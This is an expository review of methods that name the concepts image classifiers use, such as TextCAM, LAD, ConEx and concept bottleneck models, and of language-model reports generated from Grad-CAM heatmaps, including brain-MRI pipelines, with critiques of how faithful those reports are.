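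TextCAM can also split the heatmap by word. It assigns each channel to one of the chosen words, moving channels between groups as long as this brings each group's average closer to its word's embedding. It then adds up the weighted feature maps within each group. For a photograph of an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" each highlighted a different region. Because each channel belongs to exactly one group, the maps add up to Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU.

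This division does not show how well the words fit the channels. A channel that responds to water is still assigned to one of the five groups, even if none of the words relates to water. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, by contrast, reported how much its concepts left unexplained. The channel directions may also be meaningless, because CLIP's space has 512 dimensions here, and in a space of that size a direction can separate almost any two groups of 100 images, including random ones. TCAV uses a significance test to remove such directions, but TextCAM has no equivalent step.

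### One network with two output heads

Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on computer-generated scenes of red and blue cubes and balls. They froze a trained network and added two linear output heads, one to distinguish cubes from balls and the other to distinguish red from blue. For a picture of a blue cube, the two heads' Grad-CAM heatmaps were nearly identical because both marked the object. TextCAM's top word was "cube" for the shape head and "blue" for the colour head.

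The researchers repeated this on 100 new pictures per head, some with yellow cylinders added as distractions. The top word was correct every time for both heads.

This comparison is the most direct answer to the objection that the names come from CLIP rather than the classifier. Both heads received the same picture and activations, and TextCAM used the same CLIP directions and word list for both. Only the channel weights differed, so the difference in words must have come from the classifier. A program that only used CLIP to describe the picture would have produced the same word for both heads.

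The test was also very easy because the list had only six words ("red", "blue", "yellow", "cube", "ball" and "cylinder") and always included the right one. Colour and shape also varied independently in the scenes, which made them much easier to separate than a bird's yellow throat and its species. Researchers could make the test harder by adding words such as "square", "shiny" and "sky", or by training a head on a property missing from the list and seeing which word TextCAM chose.

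In a second experiment, the researchers trained a shape classifier on scenes where 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They then switched off 175 channels that carried colour information, out of 2,048. Accuracy on a test set with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes, and the heatmaps stayed much the same. The change in words reflected a real change inside the network. But the researchers had chosen the channels with a separate colour classifier, not with TextCAM's words, so the higher accuracy does not show that the words can be used to find a fault. They also did not test switching off 175 random channels for comparison.

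In a third experiment, TextCAM gave mostly shape words for networks trained on sketches and more colour words for one trained on clip art. This fits what the networks probably learned, but each network was tested on the kind of picture it was trained on. CLIP might produce shape words for a pencil sketch whatever features the classifier had used. Testing the clip-art network on the same sketches would help show whether the words depend on the network or the picture. The change in the words during training is better evidence, because they became more varied as each network learned, while the test pictures stayed the same.

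### Language-Anchored Decomposition

TextCAM names individual channels, so it works poorly when a concept is spread over several. Non-negative factorisation, which ICE and CRAFT use, finds combinations of channels but does not name them. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, instead fixes the names first and then finds the combination of channels that fits each one.

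For each class, GPT-4o-mini generates two- or three-word phrases for features such as parts, textures and settings, without using the class name. For cats, these might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". CLIP narrows the list to 25 by removing near-synonyms and favouring phrases that match pictures of the class.

The program then uses CLIP to make a map of each phrase. It makes one copy of the image for each position in a grid, usually 7 by 7 (49 copies), and draws a small red circle at that position. The circle shifts CLIP's response towards the area inside it, so how well each copy matches "a photo of pointy ears" shows roughly where the ears are. The maps for all the training images form a matrix $S$, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase.

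Ordinary factoring learns both matrices from the activations $A$. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and learns only $W$:

$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\|A - SW^\top\|^2$$

Each column of $W$ is the combination of the classifier's channels that best matches one of CLIP's maps. To explain a new image, the program keeps $W$ fixed and calculates, without CLIP, the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the classifier's activations. Each concept's amounts form its heatmap, so the heatmap's final position depends on the classifier. For electric guitars, the map for "maple neck" marked the neck in every example shown.

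The program also reports each concept's share, which is based on how much of the activations the concept reproduces, not how much it contributes to the class score. A concept could have a large share even if it fits channels that the output layer barely uses for that class.

The insertion and deletion tests measure how the concepts affect the model's decision. Higher scores are better in both, and every method had 25 concepts per class. The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-34 on 500 classes, and the Places365 results are for a ResNet-50 on 364 scene classes.

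| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD is best at restoring the prediction from a few concepts, while FACE is best at finding concepts whose removal destroys it. Because FACE also fits the network's outputs, it can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones no phrase describes. LAD gives up a little of this flexibility so that its concepts have names. LAD's deletion score rose to 0.956 with 100 phrases per class, but an explanation that long is much harder to read.

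### Testing the language anchor

The LAD paper tests whether the language contributes anything by having the program learn both matrices from the same activations, as ordinary factoring does. The insertion score fell from 0.973 to 0.942 and the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507, although the reconstructed activations still produced the same labels as before. The paper concludes that the language plays a functional role.

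The fixed maps change which directions the program finds, and the new directions have more effect on the decision. Neither score depends on what the columns are called, so these results are not evidence that the names are right. Suppose the word list in the earlier factoring example had contained "whiskers" instead of "striped coat", and CLIP had produced the same map because whiskers are also on the cat. The program would have learned the same direction, labelled it "whiskers" and got the same scores.

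A better control, which the paper does not report, would keep the method unchanged but supply the wrong phrases, for example by explaining guitars with the list for axolotls. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the benefit would come from having fixed, smooth maps rather than from the words. A sharp fall would show that the meaning of the phrases matters. The paper does show that concept scores change considerably when the program fits them to the classifier's activations, so the result is more than a copy of CLIP's maps, but it does not show whether a phrase describes the direction it ends up with.

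Some of the paper's own examples suggest that phrases do not always mark what they describe. On photographs of skin lesions, "fluid filled" and "thin membrane" marked the rim of the lesion instead of its interior, where much of the diagnostic evidence lies. LAD's deletion score on these photographs was only 0.418, though still better than CRAFT's 0.366. On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and distinct, LAD scored 0.954 and FACE 0.863.

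LAD did not transfer to a vision transformer. For a crocodile, "cold blooded" marked the surrounding rock and water, and for an elephant, "large ears" covered the whole head. The deletion score was 0.02, but it means little because the developers left the class token unchanged, and the classifier's prediction is computed from that token. Word lists written by a language model can also include traits that are true but not visible in a photograph, such as a crocodile being cold blooded.

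### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tests its concepts on the image it is explaining. GPT-4o proposes attributes for a class, such as "yellow beak", and GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever matches a phrase, searches for them in the training images. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's direction is the classifier's average activation on 100 outlined examples of that concept minus its average activation on 100 examples of other concepts.

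This direction gives each channel a weight for the concept, and a weighted sum of the feature maps shows where the concept appears. ConEx multiplies that map by a layer-wise relevance propagation map, so only places that also contributed to the class stay bright. It then blanks out the concept's area and uses the relative fall in the class probability as the concept's importance, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives an importance of 0.33. The final heatmap is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its concept's importance.

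The blanking step improves on a list of names because it checks the effect on the classifier's answer for that image. However, it tests a whole area at once. Blanking out a yellow beak removes its colour, shape and texture together, so a large drop in the classifier's score does not show that the yellow mattered.

ConEx can also use Grad-CAM for the relevance map. In pixel insertion and deletion tests on ImageNet, adding the concepts raised Grad-CAM's insertion score from 54.9 to 58.7 (higher is better) and lowered its deletion score from 12.7 to 8.9 (lower is better). The version with relevance propagation scored slightly better. These scores measure only the combined heatmap, so wrong concept names would not change them.

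In one study, 58 participants matched a concept highlighted in a photograph to one of five candidate explanations. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with ACE. ConEx's concepts are thus easier to recognise, but this does not show that the classifier relies on them. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language model's attributes could carry over into the explanations.

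### Classifiers built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids part of the problem by making its decision from named concepts. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) turns an existing network into such a model. As in LAD, CLIP scores copies of each training image, each with a red circle in a different position. A new layer then learns to predict these scores from the network's feature maps, which gives one map per concept. The model averages each map, and a new linear layer calculates the class scores from the averages.

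Each concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by its average, adjusted for what is normal in the training data. These contributions describe exactly how the new linear layer reached its answer, so checking whether it used a concept doesn't require a deletion test. But they explain the new classifier rather than the original network. On ImageNet, with 4,741 concepts, the new classifier was right for 76.26% of images, compared with 76.13% for the original. Despite their similar accuracy, the two may make different mistakes or rely on different evidence.

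Users can also edit the concept maps. When the model labelled a photograph of a traffic light "parking meter", Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the values of the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" over the lights, and the label changed to "traffic light". Editing the maps is a convenient way to explore the model, but the changed label is weak evidence that the concept names are accurate, because raising any concept with a positive weight for "traffic light" increases the score for that label, whatever the concept is called.

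*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 2026) builds its concepts from CLIP's own activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active concepts. It has 8,192 concepts, about 12 of which are active for each image patch. Each concept has a direction in CLIP's space and is named with the word whose embedding lies closest to that direction.

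This works well for general concepts but fails for more specific ones, because their directions describe only what the general ones leave out. The direction for "sailboat", for example, might contain little about boats. To name a specific concept, CFM finds the concepts that are almost always active in the same patches, treats them as its parents and adds their directions to its own before choosing a name. This also arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with "sailboat" under a more general concept for boats.

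CFM explains CLIP itself, so borrowed associations are less of a concern, but the names can still be wrong. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to describe concepts from example images and found that CFM's names were significantly closer to those descriptions than random names from the same set. Comparison with random names is a weak test, and the researchers admit that naming needs improvement. The institute's announcement, idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), is worded less cautiously and refers to "clearly defined concepts". For classification, CFM also needs a new linear layer, which reached 78.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one trained directly on CLIP's output.

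Building a decision from named concepts creates a problem of its own, called leakage. A score labelled "beak" might be slightly higher for parrots than for ducks, however visible the beak is, and the output layer could use that difference to tell them apart. The explanation would credit the beak, although the information came from elsewhere. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this as

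$$\max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I(\hat{c}; y)$ is the information the model's concept score gives about the class, $I(c; y)$ is the information the true concept value gives, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. With two equally likely classes, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the true value gives 0.3 bits and the model's score gives 0.5 bits, the leakage is 0.2.

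Moreau and colleagues add a penalty for leakage during training and report that leakage falls sharply with little loss of accuracy. But their "true" concept values for news articles with photographs come from CLIP and a similar model for text. If CLIP confuses a beak with a parrot, the "true" values contain the same error, and the leakage measure cannot detect it. To check for such errors, people would have to relabel the concepts for at least a sample of the images.

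## Reports written by language models from heatmaps, 2025 to 2026

A language model can turn a finished heatmap into paragraphs of explanation. Some researchers give the image and its Grad-CAM heatmap to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. Others first reduce the heatmap to a few details, such as the name of the brain region under the bright area, and give only those to the language model. TextCAM, by Zhao and colleagues, derives its words from the classifier's channel weights, but the models that write these longer reports are separate from the classifier and have no access to its weights or activations.

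### Showing the heatmap to a vision-language model

In an early attempt from 2024, *Using LLMs to explain AI-generated art classification via Grad-CAM heatmaps*, Castellano, Miccoli and colleagues trained a vision transformer to distinguish human artworks from AI-generated ones. They laid the heatmaps over the pictures and prompted three vision-language models to explain why the classifier had focused on the bright areas. Although the prompt explained what the heatmap meant, one of the models, InstructBLIP, often treated it as a thermal image and described the temperature of the painting's surface. LLaVa-NeXt's texts usually addressed the task correctly, but InstructBLIP's scored higher on an automatic measure based on CLIP (0.26 against 0.22). The measure compares the text with the coloured overlay, so a text about warm and cool colours can score well even if it misinterprets the heatmap.

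Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, avoid the overlay because its colours hide details of the object. Their program scales the heatmap to values $v$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each pixel of the image by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha(\beta - v))}$$

With $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with a heatmap value of 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness, one with 0.4 keeps half, and one with 0.2 keeps less than 1%. The result is a black picture with a few visible areas. Pixels with values of 0.6 and 1 both keep nearly all their brightness, so the picture does not show the writer which visible area had the strongest evidence.

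The prompt includes the object's name and a note that only the areas the classifier focused on are visible. The vision-language model must assess whether these areas lie on the object, how much of the object they cover and whether any of them fall on the background. It must also give possible reasons for the pattern, such as a similarly coloured object nearby. Its answer must contain an evaluation of five or six sentences, a justification and a score from 0 to 5. A 0 means that the visible areas have nothing to do with the object, a 2 that they cover only a small part of it, and a 5 that they cover all of it and nothing else.

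This scale gives higher scores for greater coverage, so a network that recognised cats by their ears alone would score about 2, even if the ears were an excellent clue and the heatmap was accurate.

The researchers scored 200 images themselves and compared their scores with those of two vision-language models. They also read the texts and rejected any that contained errors, did not fit the predicted object or did not match their own score.

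| Input | Vision-language model | Correlation with human scores | Texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked image | GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 85.6% |
| Masked image | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.50 | 79.4% |
| Coloured overlay | GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 75.6% |
| Coloured overlay | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.41 | 54.2% |

Masking clearly helped the texts, especially Gemini's. The researchers' scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with one another, so the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Gemini's correlation rose to 0.64 with $\beta$ at 0.6, but the researchers tried the settings on the same images they used to report the result. None of these figures measures faithfulness, because a person who accepts a text has checked it against the picture and the heatmap, neither of which shows why the classifier needed the highlighted area.

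Nguyen and colleagues ran a more informative test, with a planted fault. They trained 31 networks to distinguish cats from dogs, some of them on pictures in which every cat had a red dot in the top right corner. They counted a failure whenever a network gave a wrong label or got a low score from the vision-language model. The average failure rate was 28.7% for the normal networks and 49.5% for the ones trained with dots. The scores can therefore help to flag a suspicious network across a set of pictures. But even the normal networks failed on more than a quarter of the pictures, so a single low score means little.

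Later developers have tried to make the language model more cautious. In *AmalthAI*, Chatzisavvas, Alvanos and colleagues (2026) built a platform for archaeologists that gives a small vision-language model a picture of an artefact and its Grad-CAM heatmap. They intend the model to offer observations based on evidence, suggest plausible interpretations and indicate uncertainty when the picture shows too little. The prompt also includes information that users supply about their collection. This may make the text more relevant, but it also gives the model more background from which to draw reasons that aren't based on the heatmap.

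In *From Pixels to Explanations*, Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model a photograph of the retina and the classifier's output, and use cautious prompts to have it write a short rationale for the predicted grade of diabetic retinopathy. They scored the rationales on similarity to a reference text for the grade, agreement with the image, and coverage of expected clinical terms, which reached 0.700. A rationale that only listed the usual signs of the grade would score well on similarity and coverage, even if the classifier had relied on a camera artefact.

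### From a brain scan to a file of facts

In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (May 2026), Nguezet, Fute and colleagues describe a pipeline that never gives the scan to the language model. They start from 4,834 brain MRI images, which they merged from two public collections and which all come with an outline of the tumour. The images show 1,203 gliomas (tumours of the brain tissue), 1,707 meningiomas (tumours of the membranes around the brain) and 1,924 pituitary tumours.

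The researchers trained nine convolutional networks with two outputs each, one for the type of tumour and one for its outline. The best network, InceptionResNetV2, identified the type correctly in 460 of 483 test images, or 95%.

They generated heatmaps from this network with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. They took gradients only from the classification output, so that signals from the outlining output would not mix with the evidence for the class.

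**Thresholding.** A program turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping its brightest pixels, removing patches of fewer than 50 pixels and filling small gaps. It tries cut-offs between the 70th and 97th percentile and keeps the one whose mask best matches the true outline of the tumour. This is a serious flaw because a hospital could not run this step on a new scan without the true outline, which it would not have.

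The researchers measured the match with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and with intersection over union.

| Method | Dice score | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.384 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| Score-CAM | 0.236 | 0.155 |

If a mask and a tumour had the same area, a Dice score of 0.384 would mean that 38% of the mask lay on the tumour. These scores are low even though the program used the correct answer to choose each cut-off. The scores do not show whether the heatmaps or the network caused the mismatch. The later steps nevertheless treat the mask as the tumour.

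To name the masked regions, the program lays the mask over a slice of the Harvard–Oxford atlas, a standard map of the brain's cortex, and counts the masked pixels in each region. It resizes the atlas slice to fit the image, but the published procedure does not adjust the atlas to the shape of the individual brain. The atlas also has no region for the pituitary gland, although pituitary tumours are the largest class.

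The program saves a structured file containing the network's name, the predicted class, the heatmap method and a list of regions with their percentages. Three language models, Grok 3, Mistral and LLaMA, each turn this file into a report. The file lacks most of the information the models need for the prompt's tasks, which are to comment on whether the prediction is plausible, explain what the affected regions do, suggest treatment strategies and cite sources.

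Nguezet and colleagues judged the reports by variety of vocabulary, readability and coherence, measured as the similarity of neighbouring sentences. Grok 3's reports had the most varied vocabulary and were the most coherent. LLaMA's were the most readable, but their score of 18.85 is far below the 60 to 70 that the researchers give as the standard for professional texts. A report that placed the tumour on the wrong side of the brain could score just as well on all these measures. The researchers acknowledge that no radiologists assessed the reports and that some factual errors may remain.

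### One invented scan in two reports

A classifier might label a brain scan "glioma" and produce a heatmap with one bright patch at the front left of the brain. Given the masked scan, a vision-language model might write that the evidence is a bright mass at the front left with an irregular border typical of glioma, and rate the classifier's focus a 4.

In the atlas pipeline, suppose the patch covers 2,000 pixels, with 1,350 in the frontal pole, 150 in the neighbouring superior frontal gyrus and 500 in no labelled region. The program drops the 500 unlabelled pixels before calculating percentages, so the file lists 90% for the frontal pole and 10% for the gyrus. If the frontal pole has 5,400 pixels in this slice, the patch covers only 25% of it. A reader who sees "frontal pole (90% overlap)" could easily think the tumour fills almost the whole region.

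The table traces the statements in the two reports to their sources.

| Statement | Report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted class is glioma | Both | Classifier |
| The evidence lies at the front left | Masked scan | Classifier, through the heatmap |
| The frontal pole is affected (90% overlap) | Atlas pipeline | Classifier, through the heatmap, the threshold and the atlas |
| The area contains a bright mass | Masked scan | Writer's own view of the scan |
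| The mass has an irregular border | Masked scan | Writer's own view of the scan, or its general knowledge |
| An irregular border is typical of glioma | Masked scan | Writer's general knowledge |
| The focus deserves a 4 | Masked scan | Writer's own judgement |
| An irregular border supports the prediction | Atlas pipeline | Writer's general knowledge |
| Damage to the frontal pole can affect planning | Atlas pipeline | Writer's general knowledge |
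| Surgery is a common first treatment | Atlas pipeline | Writer's general knowledge |

Only the first three statements use the classifier's output, and all they take from it is a label and a location. A reader who has only the finished text cannot tell this, because all the sentences have the same confident tone.

### Reasons that the heatmap did not supply

The phrase "irregular border" can mean that the tumour in this scan has an irregular border, that gliomas often have one, or that the classifier chose "glioma" because of it. Even if the first two are true, the classifier might have relied on the tumour's brightness or on nearby swelling instead, and the heatmap would have a bright patch in the same place.

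In the atlas pipeline, the phrase has no basis in the file, which contains no measurement of the border. A vision-language model receives the scan, but the coarse heatmap and the threshold determine the edge of the visible area in the masked picture, and the model may describe this edge as the edge of the tumour.

In the sample report that Nguezet and colleagues published, Grok 3 supported the network's label for a scan, "meningioma", by referring to "highlighted regions near the brain's surface and meninges". Grok 3 had not seen the heatmap. The regions it listed included the insular cortex, which lies deep in a fold of the brain, and the file format has no entry for distance to the surface or the meninges. Meningiomas grow from the meninges, so the language model most likely inferred the location from the label. Even if the description was correct, it was not evidence of what the network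 had used.

A more capable language model would probably confuse heatmaps with thermal images less often and describe the scan more accurately. It still could not tell from a highlighted location why the classifier made its prediction, and its guess would be more convincing. Errors in the heatmap, such as highlighting a part of the image the network cannot use, would also appear in the text.

### Tests that remove, randomise or swap the evidence

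No published study seems to have swapped or randomised the Grad-CAM heatmaps used to generate such reports and compared the resulting texts. The closest work removes other kinds of heatmap or randomises a model that does not use images.

Lor and Lim (2025), in *Integrating Visual XAI and LLMs for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis*, asked four language models to explain a classifier's findings on chest X-rays, with and without a heatmap. The models described the typical signs of each disease from textbook knowledge when they had no heatmap, and referred to highlighted parts of the image when they had one. The paper shows only one example of this comparison, and its heatmaps came from methods other than Grad-CAM. For the 1,800 texts written with heatmaps, Lor and Lim measured readability, length and mentions of diseases, but not whether the text agreed with the heatmap. A model that receives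 a heatmap will naturally mention it, but its reasons may still come from textbook knowledge.

*DISSOLVR* (2026), a system that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, was tested with a better design. For 30 cases, its developers gave a language model evidence from a trained predictor and then from a randomly initialised one, using the same prompt template. The two sets of explanations agreed very little, with an average agreement rating of 1.63. The developers conclude that the text is strictly faithful to the evidence.

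That conclusion is too strong. A random predictor also gives different answers, so the explanations would differ even if the language model ignored the evidence and justified each answer from general knowledge. The developers also do not report how much two explanations from the same trained predictor differ. The experiment shows that the text changes with the language model's input, but not which part of the input matters or whether the text describes the input correctly.

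A swap test for the brain scan could separate these effects. The tester would keep the scan and the label "glioma" but use a heatmap whose bright patch lies at the back right. Statements about location should then change. If "irregular border" still appears when the new patch covers healthy tissue, the phrase did not come from the highlighted area. The tester would also need to run the original heatmap twice, because a language model may word its reports differently each time. If 90% of the statements recurred with the same heatmap and 85% with a swapped one, the heatmap would account for very little of the report.

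The tester could then restore the original heatmap and change only the label. If changing the label to "meningioma" also changed the description of the border to "smooth", the language model would be fitting its description of the scan to the label. In the atlas pipeline, the same tests would only require editing the list of regions or the class in the file.

Even a report that passed these tests could give a false reason, because the tests examine the language model that writes the report, not the classifier. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test reasons more directly. They ask a vision-language model a question about a picture, identify the visual features it cites in its explanation, edit those features and ask again. On 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the stated reasons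 and the features that affected the answers. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical reports. For each phrase, a program finds the matching image region, disrupts it and queries the model again, without needing a correct report for comparison.

In both studies, the same model gives the answer and writes the explanation. A report based on a heatmap explains a separate classifier's answer, so a tester would have to rerun that classifier. For example, if the report gave the tumour's border as the reason for a "glioma" result, but smoothing that border in the scan left the "glioma" score unchanged, the reason would be wrong even if the report described the image accurately.

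### The case for written reports

Readers have good reasons to want written explanations. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps for a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic". They wanted guidance that referred to specific anatomy, which a list of named regions can provide.

The user study *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) also supports written reports, though not necessarily with heatmaps. Participants rated a report with a box around the finding 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.70 for the report alone. For applicability, they rated the report with a box 3.88, the report with a heatmap 2.88, and no explanation 2.64. These ratings measure usefulness and do not show that the reports were faithful.

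The best argument for the file of facts is that it limits what the writer can invent and gives a checker something to compare with the text. How well this works depends on the language model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five models on decisions about loans, jobs and education. Each model received a person's data and the three features that most affected the prediction, with their SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its input features. The table shows how often the texts gave the correct value of a feature and the correct direction of its effect.

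| Language model | Correct value | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% |

The smaller models usually copied the values correctly but often reversed their effect. In 86% of these reversals, the text gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases because it treated longer experience as better. When the classifier had marked a student as likely to fail even though all three features were in the student's favour, two models invented past difficulties to explain the result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible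 falsehoods. A brain report could contain similar ones if the file included evidence against the predicted tumour.

Their checking method would be easy to apply to reports about images. A separate language model extracted every stated value, direction and rank from the text without seeing the correct ones, and a program compared the results with the original facts. In a manual check of 100 texts, the extraction was fully correct for 94. The method could flag "irregular border" in the brain report as a statement with no matching entry in the file.

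Better input would also leave the language model fewer gaps to fill. *XMorph* (2026), another system for brain tumours, gives its language model the predicted class, the confidence and measured features ranked by SHAP value. If one of those features measured the irregularity of the tumour's border, and the classifier used it as an input, the report could cite the border as evidence and state how much it contributed to the prediction, which a heatmap alone cannot support.

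A program can also write explanations without a language model. *RADAI*, a classifier for chest X-rays, shows a Grad-CAM heatmap beside sentences that if–else rules select for each label. These sentences cannot contain an invented border, but they are the same for every patient with the same label. For the brain scan, a program could fill a template with the label, the region and the number of highlighted pixels, and a language model could add general information about gliomas under a separate heading.
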